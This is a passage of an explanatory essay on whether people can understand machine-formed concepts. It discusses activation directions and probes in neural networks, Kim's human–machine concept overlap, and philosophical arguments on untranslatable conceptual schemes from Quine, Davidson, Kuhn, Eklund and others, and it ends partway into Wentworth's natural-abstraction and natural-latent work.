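# Can people understand concepts made by AI, and what would translating them require?

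## What machine concepts are, and what it means to understand one

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has to group things in order to act, and it learns these groupings during training rather than having them written in by programmers. A chess program learns to treat some positions alike and others differently, and a language model does the same with passages of text. A *machine concept* is a concept that an AI system forms this way, whether or not people share it. Some machine concepts match familiar human ones. Others appear to match no human word or idea, and nobody has settled whether people could come to understand these or what a translation would have to preserve.

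People who don't understand a system's concepts can't learn from the system or tell it precisely what they want. A program that diagnoses cancer better than any doctor is already useful, but Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, point out that doctors who understood the reasons for its diagnoses could build on them. When someone asks a system for "high-quality code", it acts on the meaning it learned for that phrase in training, which may differ from what the person meant. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, therefore treat understanding AI and controlling it as one communication problem.

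Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that shared concepts must come before shared values. In their example, a young child watches someone pour equal amounts of juice into a squat glass and a tall one, and thinks the tall glass has more, because they lack the concept of volume. An adult and this child could both be fully committed to fairness and still disagree about how to divide the juice.

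### Activations, representations and directions

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers it receives from the layer before. Training adjusts the *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next, to reduce the network's errors. For a language model, an error is a bad prediction of the next word or word fragment. The weights stay fixed after training, but each layer computes new numbers for every new input. The list of numbers a layer computes for an input is its *activation*.

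Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why groupings such as bridges or animals appear even though nothing in this procedure mentions them. Texts refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by many descriptions and in hundreds of languages, and what comes next often depends on its being that bridge. A network predicts better if it responds to all these descriptions in a common way, so training favours this. A pattern in the activations that stands for something in the input or the world is called a *representation*.

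Researchers often model a concept as a direction. A list of a thousand numbers picks out a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and the *linear representation hypothesis* holds that each concept has its own direction in that space. The further an activation lies along the direction for furriness, the more strongly the network represents the input as furry. Cats score high on furriness, on pointed ears and on much else, which is why their activations lie close together. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the idea as a sum:

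$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

Here $h$ is the activation and each $c_i$ is the vector (a list of numbers, as long as $h$) for one of the concepts present. Early evidence for this picture came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as though adding the same vector turned any masculine word into its feminine counterpart.

A layer of a network can represent more concepts than it has units, because the concepts' directions need not be exactly at right angles. This causes some interference between concepts. It also makes the network harder to interpret, since a single unit may help represent dozens or hundreds of concepts.

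Treating concepts as directions works well enough to support interventions. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in images. When they set its activation to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. But not all concepts are directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list the counterexamples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, including the days of the week, which some language models lay out in a circle. The weaker claim that some concepts are directions can hardly be false. Lee and colleagues want researchers who make such claims to specify the model, layer, concept and data, and to say whether the network uses the representation to produce its output or merely contains it.

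One case in their survey bears directly on translation. Researchers took a network trained on records of the board game Othello and fitted linear probes, simple formulas that try to predict some property from the network's activations. Probes for black and white discs were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, but probes for *my* discs and *your* discs reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers. The network represented the board relative to the player. This concept is easy to translate once someone has thought of it, but researchers who looked only for colours would have missed it.

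### Concept, framework, translation

A *concept* is a reusable way of grouping or describing things that helps with a task, whether a person or a machine holds it. Schut and colleagues adopt a similar definition, a "unit of knowledge" that is useful and leaves out anything irrelevant. They test whether a concept transfers, meaning that another learner can use it for a task. Anyone who learns what a beak is can use it to identify birds, and if a second chess program plays better after training on examples of a concept, the concept carried real information.

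A *conceptual framework* (or *conceptual scheme*) is a set of connected concepts that people or machines use to describe a subject and reason about it. A learner can add a single concept such as "beak" without changing the rest of what they know, but they can't learn a framework one concept at a time in this way. Rane and colleagues give the example of an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist who both use the word "motion". Aristotelian physics was meant to explain changes of quality, Newtonian physics was meant to explain the paths of projectiles, and neither physicist can assess the other's claims by their own standards. Giving the Aristotelian a definition of Newtonian motion would not help much, because the definition depends on mass and force, which would also need explaining.

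*Translation* here means a mapping from machine concepts to human words or concepts, or the reverse, that preserves what they pick out and what follows from them. Suppose a chess program groups certain positions together and gives up material whenever one arises. A label that let people recognise exactly those positions, but didn't indicate that a sacrifice was appropriate, would preserve what the concept picks out but not what follows from it. A translation is *faithful* if it matches what the system represents, rather than merely sounding right.

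### Two overlapping sets

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has given the field its standard picture of the gap between humans and machines. It shows what humans represent (H) and what machines represent (M) as two partly overlapping regions. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes the keynote in which Kim presented it.

King safety in chess is in the overlap, M∩H. Players have long talked about it, and researchers have found correlates of it inside chess engines. Rane and colleagues' example from H−M, the human-only region, is the concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk. A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, and they attribute the death to the system's lack of any such concept. The usual example from M−H, the machine-only region, is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move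 astonished commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win. Kim (2023) said in *Alignment and Interpretability* that Go players can perhaps account for the move in retrospect with pages of detail, but do not know how to generalise it.

Move 37 does not establish that M−H contains any concepts. A surprising move is not itself a concept, and Hewitt and colleagues say only that AlphaGo "may have had a general concept" behind it. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge people lack. A single move doesn't show which of these produced it. Stronger evidence comes from their study of the chess program AlphaZero, in which four grandmasters got better at solving positions chosen to show its unfamiliar concepts.

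The overlap is also less solid than it looks in the diagram. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activation tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues prefer to write "sentiment" with a subscript M, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in systematic ways. They expect the same of most apparent matches, so it is safer to treat the overlap as a matter of degree. Kim remarked that two Koreans in a room do not agree on their concepts, so H is a simplification too.

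### Whether machines have concepts at all

Some philosophers would object to putting anything in M. Nicholas Shea's book *Concepts at the Interface* describes human concepts as "plug and play" devices, which combine freely in thought and also connect to the senses, movement and feeling. For example, someone deciding whether to plant lavender by the door can imagine its look and the sound of the bees. Language models cannot see, smell or pick lavender. Fisher argues in *Distinctively Human* that they therefore cannot simulate doing so, and fail the test for having the concept.

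Beckmann and Queloz argue, by contrast, that the Golden Gate Bridge representation does much of what a concept does. It brings together different descriptions of one thing, it affects what the model writes, and it can misfire, as it did when the model described itself as a bridge. But *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that the features researchers recover from language models fall far short of human concepts, which are structured, hierarchical and compositional. It also cites comparisons in which only a fraction of the recovered features reappeared when researchers retrained the model from a different random start. If that reflects the models and not just the recovery method, a dictionary compiled for one network may be of limited use for another.

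Much of the dispute is about what the word "concept" means. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea argues that it is a theoretical term with several defensible definitions. A demanding definition requires working memory, deliberate attention and the rest of the human cognitive apparatus. A less demanding one requires only general-purpose combination, and so includes young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. Shea recommends that people who use the term say which attributes they mean and what those attributes explain.

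Translation can proceed even if a model's internal states don't meet the demanding definition of a concept. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can use that information, using it enables reliable behaviour towards the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about both the city's streets and the ink used to print it. For a traveller who navigates by it, the map represents the streets but not the ink, because nothing the traveller does depends on the information about the ink. Yetman argues that language models have representations in this sense, but stays neutral on whether these are concepts.

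A state that meets Yetman's conditions responds to some things and not others, and it affects what the system does next. A translator can therefore be right or wrong about it. If Fisher is correct, the human word "lavender" brings to mind a scent that nothing in the model corresponds to. The translation would then add that scent, which is a good reason for care, but this would not show that there was nothing to translate.

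### Checking, using, explaining

"Understanding" can mean *checking* that a result is right, *using* it in new cases, or *explaining* why it holds. Arguments about machine concepts go wrong when they shift from one of these levels of understanding to another.

A number divides by nine whenever its digits add up to a multiple of nine. The digits of 738 add up to 18, so someone who knows this rule can predict that 738 divides by nine, and a calculator confirms it (the answer is 82). A bookkeeper who has memorised the rule can use it on any figure in the ledger without knowing why it works. The explanation is that 100 is 99 plus 1 and 10 is 9 plus 1, so 738 equals seven 99s and three 9s, plus 7 + 3 + 8. The 99s and 9s all divide by nine, so 738 does too if 7 + 3 + 8 does. Someone who understands this can also say what would change if the divisor were different. The same rule must work for three,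 since 99 and 9 divide by three, but the argument gives no such rule for seven, since they don't divide by seven.

On one influential account, grasping a subject means being able to answer such "what if" questions. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, presents this account alongside a thought experiment about two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and scores 83 per cent on a test. The other computes half of *g* times the square of the time, ignoring air resistance, and scores 76 per cent. People who identify understanding with performance must prefer the table, while those who look for the right internal model will prefer the formula, which captures how distance depends on time, a relationship the table only samples.

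When people learn from machines, too, a test score can show that they can use a concept, but not whether they can explain it. A chess player may find a machine's moves in new positions and still be unable to say what makes them good. Checking a proof requires even less understanding, since software can confirm every step of one written in Lean, a programming language for machine-checkable mathematics, before any mathematician can say why the theorem is true.

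### Why a concept may be hard to understand

People may be unable to understand a machine concept because there is no word for it, because its description is too long, because it is too different from what they already know, or because no human mind could hold it. Writers on the subject often conflate these obstacles, although the first three need different remedies and the last has none.

Lacking a word for a concept is the mildest obstacle to understanding it. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and cosiness in company, and the Korean *jeong*, an affection that grows only with time. English has no equivalent for either, but English speakers can get a fair idea of both from a sentence or two, and can borrow the words. Borrowing a word does not guarantee that they understand the concept, since people can use a name to refer to something before they understand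 it.

A description can also be too long to use, even for someone who understands every part of it. Hewitt and colleagues ask the reader to imagine having no word for "house" and spelling out the whole idea each time. People would understand the description, but conversation would be slow, and they couldn't form compounds like "houseboat" and "courthouse". If a machine concept takes a book to describe, people may be able to check a single application of it but never reason with it fluently. A new word helps here too, but only if somebody has first absorbed the book.

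The same concept can be closer to one learner than to another. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help, and teaching works inside it. Kim thinks a foreigner would need to hear a great deal about Korean culture to truly understand *jeong*, which suggests that the short definition conveys less than it seems to. A more distant concept also takes longer to explain. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that communicating a concept takes dramatically less information when both sides have similar experience and have already abstracted it in similar ways. A concept that a chess grandmaster can learn from a paragraph may take a beginner a year's course. The remedy for distance is to teach the intermediate concepts first, or to start with a learner who already has them.

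The last possibility is that humans are not capable of understanding the concept. Answering a question after the 2023 talk, Kim said that some of what machines represent "might be just impossible for current human intelligence to understand". Hewitt and colleagues expect that people will not be able to reason about adversarial examples, which are inputs where a seemingly meaningless change, such as altering one word in a prompt, drastically changes the system's response.

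It is hard to see how an experiment could show that nobody can understand a concept. Even if a hundred people failed to learn it, the reason could just as easily be poor teaching or a lack of background knowledge, and a single person who learned it would disprove the claim. People might also be unable to reach one level of understanding but still reach another. A concept that depends on ten thousand quantities at once might be too complex for anyone to hold in mind or explain, but people with a computer could still check its results and perhaps use it.

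## Could there be a conceptual scheme that people can never translate?

A machine concept that nobody has managed to learn may still belong to a subject people know well, such as chess or tumours. Philosophers have asked about a more extreme case, a whole conceptual scheme that has little or nothing in common with any human one and that nobody could ever translate. They began decades before neural networks could write, and their examples are mostly foreign villagers, chemists of the past and angels. Much of the debate also applies to machines, although an interpreter can observe things about a machine that nobody could observe about a villager.

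### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who visits people whose language is unrelated to any known one, with no interpreter. He called this task *radical translation*. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions to see when people agree. Suppose they agree whenever a rabbit is in view and never otherwise.

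The guess could still be wrong. "Gavagai" might refer to rabbit parts or to a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present wherever there is a rabbit. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first need to know which local phrase means "is the same as". If the linguist translates that phrase as "is part of the same animal as", then "rabbit part" fits the answers as well as "rabbit" does.

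Quine concluded that two incompatible translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. This is the *indeterminacy of translation*. He thought more evidence could not settle which manual is right, because no fact, even a physical fact about the speakers' brains, makes one right and the other wrong. Researchers who study neural networks have a similar problem when rival explanations fit the same network. Indeterminacy is a different problem from untranslatability, though, because Quine's linguist has more than one translation that fits.

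### Davidson on total failure

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson (1974) built on Quine's method to argue that nobody can make sense of an untranslatable scheme. He was arguing against the view that people with different schemes live, in effect, in different worlds, each with its own truths. He pointed out that people who believe in untranslatable schemes always manage to describe them. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", but he used English to report what Hopi sentences meant.

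Davidson first takes total failure, where an interpreter can translate no significant range of the other language's sentences. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People whose languages translate into each other share a conceptual scheme, so a wholly different scheme would need a wholly untranslatable language.
2. To make sense of that, an interpreter needs some way to recognise a language as a language without translating it.
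3. Philosophers have offered two: a scheme *organises* the world or experience, or it *fits* the world or experience.
4. Only a language that picks out familiar things can organise them, and an interpreter could translate at least some of such a language.
5. To fit all possible evidence is simply to be true.
6. A wholly different scheme would therefore be largely true but untranslatable, and nobody understands truth, as applied to language, apart from translation.

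A short argument against the possibility of an untranslatable conceptual scheme is that any evidence that an interpreter can't make sense of some activity is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. Davidson believed this but thought it needed an argument, which he based partly on the link between speech and belief. Someone who asserts a proverb must intend to present themselves as believing it, and it is hard to see how an observer could credit them with such a specific belief without understanding their words. Adding an intermediary doesn't make an untranslatable scheme more plausible. Suppose that people can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but people can't translate Plutonian. People would have only the Saturnians' word that Plutonian was being translated, and might start to wonder whether they had understood the Saturnians.

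Organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and someone told to organise the closet itself without touching them would be baffled. Likewise, a language can organise the world only by sorting the things in it. Davidson accepts that one language may have a predicate (a describing expression, such as "is furry") with no equivalent in another. But an interpreter can recognise this gap only because so much of the surrounding language translates.

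The last step relies on the logician Alfred Tarski. His *Convention T* is a test for any theory of truth for a language $L$. For every sentence of $L$, the theory must imply a statement of the form

$$s \text{ is true in } L \text{ if and only if } p$$

where $s$ names the sentence and $p$ is its translation into the language of the theory. For German, one such statement is that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. For an untranslatable language, there is nothing to put in place of $p$. Davidson took Convention T to express the best available understanding of truth, and inferred that "true but untranslatable" is not a description anyone understands.

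### Partial failure and charity

Partial failure of translation sounds more modest, since most of the language translates and the interpreter can use that part to explain how the rest differs. Davidson objects that an interpreter who knows only which sentences people accept as true cannot tell what the sentences mean without knowing what the people believe, or what they believe without knowing what the sentences mean. In his example, a companion sees a ketch and calls it a handsome yawl. (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place.) The companion may have misjudged the mast's position, or may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If the companion has good eyesight and a clear view, they probably use the word differently.

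Davidson's solution, the *principle of charity*, is to assume that speakers are mostly right by the interpreter's own standards, and to match each sentence they accept with something that is true when they accept it. He thought that interpreters have no choice, because until they have matched many sentences they have no basis for calling anyone mistaken.

An interpreter can therefore find differences only against a background of agreement. The interpreter can treat each one as a difference of opinion or a difference in concepts, and Davidson held that no evidence forces the choice. So partial failure of translation doesn't give "a different conceptual scheme" a clear meaning either. Davidson didn't conclude that everybody shares one scheme, because he argued that this claim makes no sense if we can't make sense of schemes differing.

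### Where the argument is weakest

Davidson's claim that a scheme must either organise something or fit something comes from a survey of philosophers' metaphors, and there may be other options. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) suggest that people might recognise an activity as intelligent because it sorts objects into categories, yet find that no human categories match. Davidson could fairly reply that people would still share the objects, which makes this one of the local gaps in translation he allows. But he would then be conceding most of what matters to someone who studies machine concepts.

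Under the rule of charity, interpreters look for resemblance to their own scheme, so any scheme they succeed in interpreting will turn out to resemble theirs. Davidson himself quotes Quine's remark that translators are bound to adapt an alien pattern to their own. But the rule doesn't imply that interpreters will succeed with everything that has concepts.

Convention T has the same limitation. It implies that nobody can write a theory of truth for a language they can't translate, but sentences in that language might still be true. Davidson needs the stronger claim that the idea of a true but untranslatable sentence is unintelligible.

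Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that the idea of such a scheme makes sense. He considers people with a permanent mental age of nine, who will never grasp many truths that other adults understand, including much of mathematics. There could be beings whose understanding exceeds that of ordinary adults by just as much, and they might understand things no human ever could. The point holds even if the people with a mental age of nine are the only people in the world. If one of them suspected that some truths were beyond them all, they would be right, although nobody could give an example.

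Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, replies that Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in such truths but never discusses Davidson's appeal to Tarski. Davidson denied only that there are truths a human language can't *express*, and a language may express things its speakers can't grasp. In Edward's example, a child who knows the rules of chess asks why a player has resigned. The players explain, in words the child knows, how the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. They also demonstrate it on the board, but the child still can't follow.

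This defends Davidson's view, but a translation that no human could follow would then satisfy him, and it would be useless to people who hoped to learn from a machine. Edward's example also works only because the players can build the explanation from concepts the child already has. It is disputed whether people could build every alien concept from human ones.

Colin McGinn, in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, reaches a conclusion close to Davidson's without appealing to truth. Nobody can have the concept of someone else's concept of red without having the concept of red. So if people can think about an alien's concepts, they share those concepts, and the scheme isn't alien. If they can't, all they can do is point at the alien and say "that scheme", with no idea what they are talking about. McGinn allows that such schemes may exist, but claims that nobody can form the idea of one.

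But people can know things about a concept they don't have. Someone born blind can know that red is a colour, that ripe tomatoes have it and that drivers stop for it. Someone who never learned calculus can know that engineers use derivatives to work out how fast things change. Such descriptions let people think about a concept, though not use it. McGinn contrasts alien concepts with alien anatomy, which people could at least look at. People can also look at the internal structure of a neural network.

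### Learning without translating

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, had a different answer. Davidson had teased him for describing science before a revolution in the language of the scientists who came after it. *Kuhn on Translation* (2024) examines Kuhn's earlier account, which invited this criticism by describing scientists on either side of a revolution who recognise that they belong to different language communities and work to become translators. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), Kuhn separated translating a language from learning it. He pointed out that Quine's linguist starts by learning, and that a person can learn a language without being able to translate it into their own.

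One of his examples is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies gave off. A modern translator can often say what these chemists were referring to. Their "dephlogisticated air", for example, was sometimes oxygen and sometimes air with extra oxygen. But no modern word can replace "phlogiston" throughout. A translation that uses a different phrase in each place would preserve much of what the old words referred to, but it would lose the theory, in which one substance explained both why things burn and why metals resemble each other. Historians instead learn "phlogiston" along with related terms such as "principle" and "element", from examples of how chemists used them, and can then follow the old arguments as the chemists did.

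Kuhn thought that in cases like this there is usually no adequate translation, whereas Quine saw too many. Still, the failures Kuhn had in mind are local. Historians teach the old vocabulary in ordinary modern English, which shares most of its words with the English of the phlogiston chemists. Davidson could accept all of this. Kuhn adds a possible remedy. If nobody can translate a machine's framework, some people might still learn it as they would a second language, though they would then have trouble reporting what they had learned to anyone who hadn't.

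### Alien languages

Kuhn's chemists named things and described them, as modern chemists do. Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, asks whether there could be languages that don't do this. His book *Alien Structure* (2024) opens with an explorer who meets a scientifically advanced people whose language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives. The explorer teaches them a human language, and they can't believe that reality could contain what would make its sentences true.

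Mahant (2025), reviewing Eklund's book *Alien Structure*, warns that Eklund counts a language as alien only if the meanings of its sentences are structured differently from those of English sentences. Having concepts with no English equivalent isn't enough, and neither is having a strange grammar. For example, a language might have only one type of word, so that a whole sentence reads "αβγ". But if that just means that α, β and γ stand in some relation to each other, English can say it too.

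Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, distinguishes three possibilities. The mildest is a language with very odd predicates. The standard example is Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to anything green and observed before some future date, or blue and not so observed. Eklund finds it plausible that some human language has predicates like this, but he doesn't call such a language alien, since "grue" is still a predicate. The second possibility is a language whose sentences are built from parts that neither name nor describe things. The third is a language that has nothing true or false in it and represents the world in some other way.

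It is hard to find a convincing example of a language without names or predicates. The philosopher Agustín Rayo has described one whose strings of symbols, all of the same type, correspond to sets of possible worlds, somewhat as coordinates correspond to places. A sceptic can doubt that these strings represent anything, or that they are as alien as they look. Eklund admits that every proposed example may face such doubts. He believes in alien languages mainly because he sees no good reason to think them impossible, and because he thinks it would be a miracle if human languages already included every possible kind. These are reasons not to assume that all languages work like human ones, but a translator can't use them to work out what to look for.

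Kevin Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, argues that no language is alien in Eklund's sense. Suppose angels use the word "flurg" for something humans have no word for. An English speaker can introduce a new word, F, for whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund objects that F wouldn't represent the thing in the same way as "flurg" does. A bare label, "A", could stand for the fact that Socrates is wise, but unlike the sentence "Socrates is wise", it wouldn't show that the fact consists of an object and a property.

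Richardson replies that it could. Let the crossbar of the "A" stand for Socrates and the upside-down V for being wise, so that the two joined together stand for Socrates being wise. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves structure in this way a *homomorphism*. If $h$ maps the parts of one language's expressions to parts of another's, it is a homomorphism when

$$h(a * b) = h(a) \circ h(b)$$

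where $*$ is how the first language combines parts and $\circ$ is how the second does. In other words, combining two parts and then translating the result gives the same expression as translating each part and then combining them. Given such a mapping, Richardson argues, English speakers could introduce words that show whatever structure the angels' words show.

He claims only that nothing rules this out in principle, and accepts that people might never manage it in practice. This is a weak guarantee, because someone who doesn't know what "flurg" means can declare that F has the same structure as "flurg" without learning anything about flurgs.

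Richardson thinks that what is missing is in the speaker's mind. A person understands a sentence *indirectly* if they know that it means such and such. They understand it *directly* if hearing it makes them think the thought it expresses, as "the cat is on the mat" makes an English speaker think of a cat on a mat. People might understand the angels' language indirectly but lack the mental abilities to understand it directly. Richardson proposes that a language is alien because of the mental abilities that direct understanding requires. People may still have those abilities. For example, he imagines a language that nobody can understand directly without mental imagery. If ordinary languages don't require imagery, this one is alien, even though humans can form mental images.

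### Machines with alien content

Cappelen and Dever applied the philosophy of language to AI in their book *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). One of their examples is a credit system that produces the words "Lucie is high risk". Although the words are English, they may not mean what a bank manager would mean by them. On many theories, words get their meanings from things such as speakers' intentions, which a credit system may not have. Cappelen and Dever therefore took theories of human meaning and removed whatever is peculiar to humans. For instance, a theory in which the speaker's knowledge helps to fix what words mean could be adapted so that, for an AI system, the knowledge of the people who use its output does this instead.

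In their 2024 paper, they consider what happens if this isn't enough because the content itself is alien. They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches through medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data, and finds a crucial factor. It is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure, and no human word or combination of words describes it. People might still learn this category from examples, as they learn other predicates. They would have less evidence for interpreting a system that makes maps and keeps redesigning its own methods. Its maps might eventually mix spatial, temporal and political relations in a geometry that nobody could follow.

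Cappelen and Dever also doubt that radical translation could start, because it depends on the speaker having beliefs and desires. In their view, familiar AI systems have nothing like desires, and have beliefs only by analogy. But the language model they discuss is GPT-3, which did little but continue text. An AI agent that spends hours repairing a program tries one approach, drops it and tries another, so an interpreter can at least ask what it is trying to achieve.

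Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words mean nothing, because literal meaning requires certain intentions that language models can't plausibly have. Even if this is right, it applies only to the outputs. A state inside the model could still meet Yetman's conditions for representing something, and a translator could work on that state.

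If a system does have alien content, Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to deal with it. One is to find human content that is close enough or that does a similar job. For example, a description of a painting leaves a lot out but captures part of what the painting represents. "I am in pain" reports pain rather than expressing it as "ouch" does, but someone who swaps one for the other will rarely go wrong.

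The other way is to adopt the alien concept and give it a name, such as "gloobish". This is too easy if "gloobish" only means "has the feature that makes the system's red light flash". Anyone can use such a word straight away, but they gain nothing over quoting the machine, and Richardson's F has the same defect. Cappelen and Dever want the word to mean the feature itself. People often rely on each other to use words in this way. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because other people know the difference. It is less clear whether people can rely on a machine like this, because relying on experts may involve respect for what they know, and a machine may not know anything in that sense.

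Translating human concepts into machine concepts matters too. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being, but nobody can give that exact rule to a system with no concept of injury. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for a concept the system has that depends on facts about human flourishing. A rule based on this substitute would be only as good as the substitute's match with the human concept of injury.

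### A speaker trained on human text

Davidson's interpreter starts with no shared language and can observe only what speakers do and say. Researchers interpreting a large language model share a language with it, because it learned from human writing, and they can also read and change its internal states.

Training a model to predict human text makes it easier to apply the principle of charity to it. The model will mostly produce sentences that people accept about snow, cats and Paris, so an interpreter finds plenty of agreement from the start. It is hard to believe that such a model's entire conceptual scheme has nothing in common with any human one. The case is less clear for AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, though it shares the board and the rules with human players.

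But agreement in words is weaker evidence of shared concepts than it looks, as Davidson himself pointed out. He imagined being a Minister of Scientific Language who wants people to talk about physiological states instead of thoughts and emotions. Even if people adopt the new phrases, they may be using them to express the old concepts. Similarly, a model's use of familiar phrases doesn't show that it has the familiar concepts.

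Eklund considers a more radical version of this worry. The philosopher Gabe Dupre has argued that deep learning is meant to reproduce what people say, using general learning methods, whereas humans rely partly on innate structures specific to language. If so, a model's English sentences might look familiar but have an alien underlying structure. Eklund calls this speculation and sees several problems with it. One is that a general-purpose learner could learn the structure English actually has. He sees less reason to expect human structure in a language that AI systems develop for themselves.

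Access to internal states weakens Davidson's argument more. He asked how anyone could recognise a scheme without translating it, and researchers can partly answer that, at least for single concepts. They can find a state that responds to some chess positions and not others, suppress it, and see whether the program plays worse, before anyone knows what the state represents. They can also train a second program on examples of the concept, as in Schut and colleagues' transfer test. This avoids the problem with the Saturnians, because researchers can tell from the second program's results whether it learned something, without relying on its word.

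An untranslated state can group chess positions into kinds, and another system can learn to play better by studying examples of them. These are reasons to reject the objection, which a defender of Davidson might raise, that the state is just machinery, like a gear in a clock. A stronger objection is that all of this happens within chess, whose pieces and rules people already understand. Such evidence can show that a system has concepts nobody has translated yet, in a subject people can describe, but not that it has a wholly alien scheme. Davidson never denied that a language could have gaps of the smaller kind.

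His claim about partial failure looks more vulnerable. If an image model labels a ketch "yawl", researchers could test what the internal state that produces the label responds to. If it responds strongly to every boat whose smaller mast is where a ketch's is, the model uses the word differently. If it normally responds to yawls and this picture was blurred, the model made a mistake. Quine would insist that more than one translation still fits the results, and he may be right, but the tests would rule out some translations that the labels alone allow.

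Nobody has described a wholly untranslatable scheme, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since saying what it was about would begin to translate it. Nagel gives a good reason to think that some truths may be beyond human understanding, but he cannot say what they are. Partial failures are much easier to describe. A system might find a cause of early deaths that no existing word refers to, or use a framework that takes years to learn and that its students can't summarise for anyone else. It might also give a correct explanation in plain English that no human can follow. Davidson's argument doesn't rule out any of these. At most, it implies that anyone who identifies such a failure must already have translated a good deal.

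## Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

Davidson's argument allows for many local gaps between human and machine concepts. How many there are depends partly on where concepts come from. If some ways of grouping things fit the world better than others, very different learners should end up with much the same concepts, and translators would mostly have to match them up.

John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems do what people want, proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis* to explain why different learners might arrive at the same concepts. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth thinks most physical systems are like this, so a short summary of one part contains everything that matters to distant parts. Under the hypothesis, these summaries are the concepts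 people use every day, and many other kinds of mind will learn them too.

One objection is that even people don't all have the same concepts, though their brains are nearly identical. In the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, one reader points out that some ancient cultures had no number zero. Another describes how traditional Polynesian navigators sailing between two islands imagine a third and track its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought this third island was an emergency refuge, but it may not exist.

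Wentworth replied that minds need not all use the same abstractions. A tribe on an island near the equator may never see snow and so never use the concept. He claims instead that natural abstractions are distinct, so no other natural abstraction is almost the same as snow. If so, any two people with an intuitive notion of snow have the same notion, which would help explain how people can learn a word from a few examples. But this version of the hypothesis allows a machine to have natural concepts that people have never needed.

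*Natural Abstractions*, a critical summary of Wentworth's work, separates the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from the further hypothesis that redundant information is the right mathematical description of them. Researchers can use a theorem about redundant information to work out which concepts would translate, but they need experiments to find out which concepts real systems learn.

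### Natural latents

A *latent variable*, or *latent*, is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. For example, people infer a coin's bias, the probability that it lands heads, from the flips they see. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) treat concepts as latents. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain their observations differently. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

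Alice and Bob first divide their observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice's latent $\Lambda$ then has to meet two conditions. *Mediation* requires that $\Lambda$ explain everything that connects the two parts, so that someone who knows $\Lambda$ learns nothing more about one part from the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

*Redundancy* requires that each part be enough to work out $\Lambda$ without the other:

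$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Real cases rarely satisfy redundancy exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also allow an approximate version, $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon$, where $H$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains once $X_i$ is known, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. They call a latent that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. An example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the other details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about a distant one.

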